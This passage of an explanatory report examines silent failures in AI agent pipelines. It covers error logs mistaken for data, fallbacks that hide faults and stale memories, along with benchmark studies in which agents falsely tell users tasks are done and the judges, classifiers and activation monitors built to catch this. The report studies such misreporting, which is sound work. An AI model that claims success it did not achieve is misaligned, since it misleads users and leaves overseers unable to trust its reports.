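The invented crisis began with a character that a program couldn't encode:

1. A nightly job used a language model to extract points from about 290 notes, and then to look for connections between them.
2. A malformed character in the collected text interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model. The request arrived incomplete, and the server rejected it with HTTP error 400.
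3. A logging function wrote the error message to standard output, the stream that programs normally use for results. The calling script captured that stream and saved its contents as if they were points from the notes.
4. The model received these error messages when it was asked to find connections. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a company that hosts AI models.
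5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The failure was signalled at step 2 but became silent at step 3. The most important repair was a short change that sent log messages to the separate error stream. Wu also added code to clean up malformed characters, and instructions that warned the model about error text in its input. The instructions alone would have been a weaker fix because they depend on the model recognising the messages as errors.

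Another incident involved no error. After finishing a task, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the program running the agent had reserved. Whenever that file contained anything, the program instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed this acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user's messages got no answer for 13 hours.

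The agent had saved its notes correctly, and reading the file back would have confirmed this. A postcondition check covers only the effects someone thought to test, and nobody had expected that saving notes could stop the assistant from replying. The system now intercepts the agent's attempts to write to that file.

### How ordinary code swallows a signal

Wu's 60-day failure concerned backups to an external drive. macOS had denied the scheduled jobs access to the drive. It also blocked the tools that Wu was using to investigate, and the diagnostic program recorded their empty output as normal. Programmers often produce the same ambiguity deliberately, to stop a program from crashing:

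```python
def find_orders(customer):
    try:
        return database.search(customer)
    except ConnectionError:
        return []
```

If the database is unreachable, this function returns an empty list, just as it does for a customer with no orders. An agent that receives the list may tell the customer that no orders exist. Wu fixed the diagnostic tools by capturing their error messages separately and giving blocked access its own result label.

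Code can also pass on an error without the information about what caused it. The failed digest in Wu's table had switched to a backup model provider whose free quota was used up. The provider's response included this explanation, but one program wrapped it in a general "502" error, the next didn't read it, and a third kept only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". By this report's definition, the failure was signalled, but Wu counts it as silent because the alert contained nothing a person could act on.

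Another mistake is to report attempts as results. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many it had submitted, even though the receiving service had rejected every submission. A control for clearing cached pages also reported success for pages that didn't exist. Leth, a developer who works with the coding agent Claude Code, later found that three features released in the same quarter had reported success without checking for it.

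A fallback can hide the fault that triggered it. In Wu's assistant, a weekly review normally used a language model. When the model call failed, a simple text filter produced leftover headings instead, but the status file still recorded that a model had been used. The review looked plausible enough that the fault went unnoticed for weeks. A practitioner's note, *Apparent success is an unreliable health signal in framework-owned tool loops*, recommends recording a successful fallback separately from a successful normal run. This separate record is more important with agents because they often improvise fallbacks. If a script for fetching a web page breaks and the agent opens the page in a browser instead, the user gets the page, but nobody learns that the script needs repair.

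Schedulers often rely on a program's exit code, but a zero, the code for success, may mean only that the program ended without reporting an error. In Wu's system, an automated tool added validation code to eight job scripts but left out a line the code needed. Each script hit an error, caught it, skipped the validation and carried on, so its exit code would probably have shown nothing wrong. In the nine-hour outage, a restart script reported success without checking whether the service was working again.

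### Why the tests passed

Many of Wu's tests contained the same mistake as the code they tested. The program that looked for a file in three wrong places passed because its tests used a folder layout based on the same wrong assumption. In another case, 12 tests passed on text with a heading format that the live system never produced. The live system then sent three messages instead of four.

The program that ran the governance checks looked for each check's code in one field, but 67 checks had it in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran empty code, which always succeeds. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. Wu now requires such a test for every new check.

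Unit tests found almost none of the failures in the study, but this is weak evidence about their value, because any fault they caught never became a silent incident. In a review of 15 incidents, Wu judged that the governance checks in place at the time would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. Wu also judged that the checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

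### False results in memory

Fixing the code may not remove false information the agent has already saved. Wu's system once stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a macOS privacy setting. The stored message didn't show that it came from a monitoring program, so the model treated it as part of the conversation.

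Summaries can also lose the source of a claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, warns that merging memories can turn a cautious finding into a definite one, so "no match in the first 1,000 records" might become "no match". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that an assistant's memory could turn the assistant's own proposal into an apparent instruction from the user, even though the user had never accepted it.

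A memory can also be correct when the agent saves it and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule a calendar event with a list of "attendees", then renamed that field to "guests". Agents that had used the old name often used it again, even when the current tool definition listed the new one. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants.

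Across several changes of this kind, and with complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done. The problem appeared whether the outdated experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved skill. Reading the stored result back after writing it helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

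Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept outdated calls, so these rates don't apply to services that reject such calls. But they cite tests in which four of five API endpoints in real use ignored an unknown parameter without returning an error.

A saved result can become false even if the tool stays the same. Suppose an agent checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on an AI model signed with a security key, and the key is later revoked. The revocation notice names only the key, so the agent may never connect it with the library. Wang, Wu and colleagues simulated such cases in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026). Agents that stored separate facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this way. When the memory also recorded what each result depended on, the rate fell to 0.3%. This worked best when the conversation stated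 the dependencies alongside the result. When they came up in separate sessions, the rate was between 9.4% and 22.1%.

An agent can keep a false memory even when it is shown the correct information. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines logs of an agent that had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. The agent saw the correct task before every attempt, but all 14 of its saved notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, its notes always named the right object.

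Deleting a false memory may not be enough either, because the agent may already have acted on it and saved a record of those actions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can relearn the same wrong rule from such records. The researchers found signs of this but did not establish how often it happens. Their alternative keeps records of past tasks but writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. It had the highest average success rate in seven of nine comparisons. This method still depends on the records being right, and a record of the calendar call would show only that the service had accepted the call.

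## Can an observer tell whether the task was done?

When an agent writes "your refund has been processed", the user is in the same position as an agent whose tool has just replied "cancelled", because the message reports success but the effect may be missing. A company with thousands of such conversations might ask a second model to judge from the transcripts which tasks succeeded. In one large set of customer-service tests, agents claimed success at the end of almost half of their failed airline and retail runs, and models that judged the transcripts could barely tell those runs from successful ones. Checking the database works much better, but it requires knowing what the database should contain.

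An agent can falsely claim success even when no tool has misled it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says that it has added the request, but it never made the change, and the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

### How often agents claim success falsely

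Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has working tools. The runs came from eight model families, and the benchmark had marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labelled ambiguous. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

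| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% (48% in the paper's text) | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to give reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

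A user who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs a different number, the share of such claims that are false. Airline and retail together had about 601 false successes and 4,538 successful runs. Even if every successful run ended with a claim, the share of false ones would be

601 / (601 + 4,538) ≈ 12%.

It would be higher if some successful runs ended without one.

Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a status field. The two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail" had 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) the agent wrote "success". These designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of those claims were false. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old, and newer ones may do better. But the labels are more reliable than those for τ²-bench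 because they don't depend on how the agent phrased its last message.

Some of the τ²-bench claims that Advani counted as false may have been true. The benchmark's database check requires the final state to match the expected one exactly, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains. If an agent cancels a booking that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the run fails even though the agent's statement "your booking has been cancelled" is true.

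The simulated customers also make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of the airline and 12% of the retail conversations sampled. Agents in Advani's data failed about 22% of runs in both domains. If customers made such errors about as often in those runs, a fair number of the failures could be runs in which the agent did what the customer asked and truthfully said so.

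### Why telecom is different

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result. The customer has 15 tools for reading the state of a simulated phone and 15 for changing it. The agent can change the customer's account, but it can't see the phone.

In one task, John Smith's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. He does, and tells the agent that the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then suggests reseating the SIM card. When the status bar shows full signal, he ends the conversation. His instructions say to consider the problem solved when the phone shows a signal, so an assurance from the agent isn't enough, and he in effect runs a postcondition check. In the airline and retail tasks, the customer has no tools and can only rely on what the agent says.

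This could explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes, but the domains also differ in other ways, including vocabulary. The phrases that Advani counts as a claim suit refunds and bookings. In John Smith's case, which succeeded, the agent's last message contains none of them. The agent says it is glad that reseating the card "resolved your issue". A false claim in that style would have been classed as ambiguous. But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be only 21%, less than half the airline rate.

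The domains also differ in how they are graded. The telecom tasks test a few conditions that the customer can see, such as whether the phone has service. An airline or retail run can fail because of a database detail that no customer would notice. Advani presents the effect of a customer who can check as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from one domain and 15 false successes.

The benchmark already has a mode that could help test this, in which the agent gets the phone's tools and works without a customer. If false claims stayed rare, the readable status bar would matter more than the second reader. Barres and colleagues measured only task success, which was roughly 20 points higher for two older models when they worked alone. Involving the customer may therefore prevent false claims and also make the task harder. Giving a retail customer a read-only page of their own orders would be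 a simpler test, and perhaps a better one.

### Judges that read the transcript

Advani scored judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

Five models judged a sample of τ²-bench runs under five prompts. Some prompts gave a checklist, asked for a turn-by-turn review or left out everything the agent had said. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.58. Four of the five judges did better without the message, which supports Advani's explanation that judges take confident wording as evidence of completion. Three judges that Advani examined more closely rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for runs with confident endings than for runs with admissions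 of failure.

Three of the judges also received the task's specification, including the list of expected actions. They could have compared this list with the calls in the transcript, but even Sonnet, the best judge, scored only 0.63. In Jeffries's archive experiment, however, checkers rejected every false answer once the tool's output contained the missing facts. Comparing one answer with one fact is easier than auditing a long conversation against a list. Sonnet was also the newest judge, so later models may do better.

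Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54, but that test can't show whether judges work. It contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5.

### A classifier that counts words

Simple classifiers did better than the judges on τ²-bench. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in the runs, and they scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. A much larger neural network did no better. Scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

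The classifier's advantage in practice is harder to estimate, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the best judge's. Advani writes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as that judge for the same amount of human review. If each flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the judge 13%. But when almost half the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can't catch more than about 21% of them, however good the judge is. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture of runs, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

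A classifier trained on wording also doesn't check whether anything happened. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 honest closing messages as confident claims, which turned those runs into false successes. The classifier flagged only 10 of them.

### Detection from the shape of the run

Instead of reading what the agent wrote, a monitor can look at how the run unfolded, for instance how many steps it took and whether it repeated itself. Pathak and colleagues tested this on 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 runs of a research and writing assistant, both built from several agents. (The larger set probably has 4,725 runs, which is what the counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to.)

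A classifier trained on labelled examples was right in 98% of cases on the first system and 95% on the second. A method that learned only from normal runs was right in 96% and 90%. Calling every run anomalous would have been right about 62% and 64% of the time.

These scores are high partly because of how Pathak and colleagues defined an anomaly. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. The classifier received the total number of steps and the number of different steps, which together nearly reveal whether anything was repeated. It could therefore learn the labelling rule without detecting whether the task was done.

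Under that rule, an agent counts as anomalous if it looks up a booking again to confirm a cancellation, but as normal if it follows the expected path and accepts a false "cancelled". The few anomalies the classifier missed were mostly short runs with no loops or errors.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked inside the agent's model instead. Their test set, SILENT-Bench, uses airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Their monitor needs no examples of failure. Just before each action, it records the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, as a list hₜ of length d. From runs known to have succeeded, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. It then scores each step by its distance from that norm:

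zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

The score of a run is that of its most unusual step. On 660 runs, only 64 of them successful, the monitor compared with simpler signals as follows:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Detector for repeated steps | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model as judge | 0.43 |

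The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Counting steps did surprisingly well, though this depends on the domain, since failed airline runs were longer than successful ones but failed retail runs were slightly shorter. When Naagarajan and Streif allowed for transcript length, the score for activations fell to 0.68.

The text signal had scored 0.81 on an earlier set of runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer, but it dropped almost to chance when a different model played the customer. A monitor that reads text may be picking up the customer's style as well as the agent's mistakes, as could Advani's classifier.

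In many SILENT-Bench failures, the agent openly gives up and hands the customer to a human rather than falsely reporting success. On failures without any tool error, the activations scored 0.62 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.72). A calculator test came closer to false success because its failures were confident wrong answers. With one of the models, the activations scored 0.73 on that test and the text signal scored 0.58.

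The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't normally have. And somebody has to establish which runs succeeded before the monitor can learn from them.

False alarms limit the monitor further. If it wrongly flags 10% of good runs, its published precision implies that it catches about 63% of bad ones. When 5% of runs fail, the share of alarms that are correct is

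(0.05 × 0.63) / (0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 25%.

When 1% fail, it is 6%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

They also replayed the runs to find the step at which each one went wrong, checking after each write whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. The agent had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, it had stopped too early, and a person who noticed in time could have finished the task.

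### Reading the final state

ThinkingBox, the Microsoft system behind the quiet-room example, checks the records the agent leaves behind. Each task starts from known data, and a program compares the final database with the expected end state. The quiet-room task passes only if the request appears on the booking and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent can make its calls in any order. *Agent-Diff* (2026) also compares the state of the whole environment, which reveals damage to unrelated records that the user would have no reason to check.

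Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 such tasks 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but all 20 times on only 11%. An observer who verifies one run therefore can't assume that the next run of the same task will also succeed.

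In about 10% of failed runs, averaged across models, the agent's change to the database went through without an error but left it in the wrong state. The agent might have updated the wrong record or set the wrong status, and it sometimes reported success. Such runs made up 28% of failures for o3-pro, an older model, and 2% for Claude Opus 5, or about 22% and less than 1% of all their runs, respectively. These shares are probably too low, because Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main label, and if a run also had an earlier tool error, they could have labeled it with that error instead.

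Tool errors and failed lookups that the agent didn't recover from accounted for about 80% of failures on average, and for 96% with Claude Opus 5. Most transcripts of failed runs therefore contain a visible clue. The clue is less useful if successful runs often contain similar errors, and Li and colleagues don't report how often they do.

A check of the final state ignores what the agent told the user, which is the opposite weakness to a transcript judge's. ThinkingBox doesn't check the closing message for 477 of its 507 tasks. These include all the retail tasks, so an agent that correctly refunds an order and then says it couldn't would still pass. An agent that fails gets the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success. Measuring false success requires checking both the message and the state, as Advani's labels do.

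A benchmark can compare whole databases because its designers wrote down the right answer in advance. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one defensible outcome. A company has no expected database for a real customer's request, so it can usually check only part of the result. It can easily test whether the special-requests field is empty, but testing whether a refund followed a policy of several thousand words is much harder.

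Advani suggests using a classifier to choose runs for review, and checking the environment directly where mistakes would have serious consequences. Among 1,000 runs that either succeeded or falsely claimed success, about 70 would be false successes at the published rates. The classifier would flag 100 runs. A reviewer who checked those against the database would find about 50 of the false successes, and the other 20 would go unnoticed.
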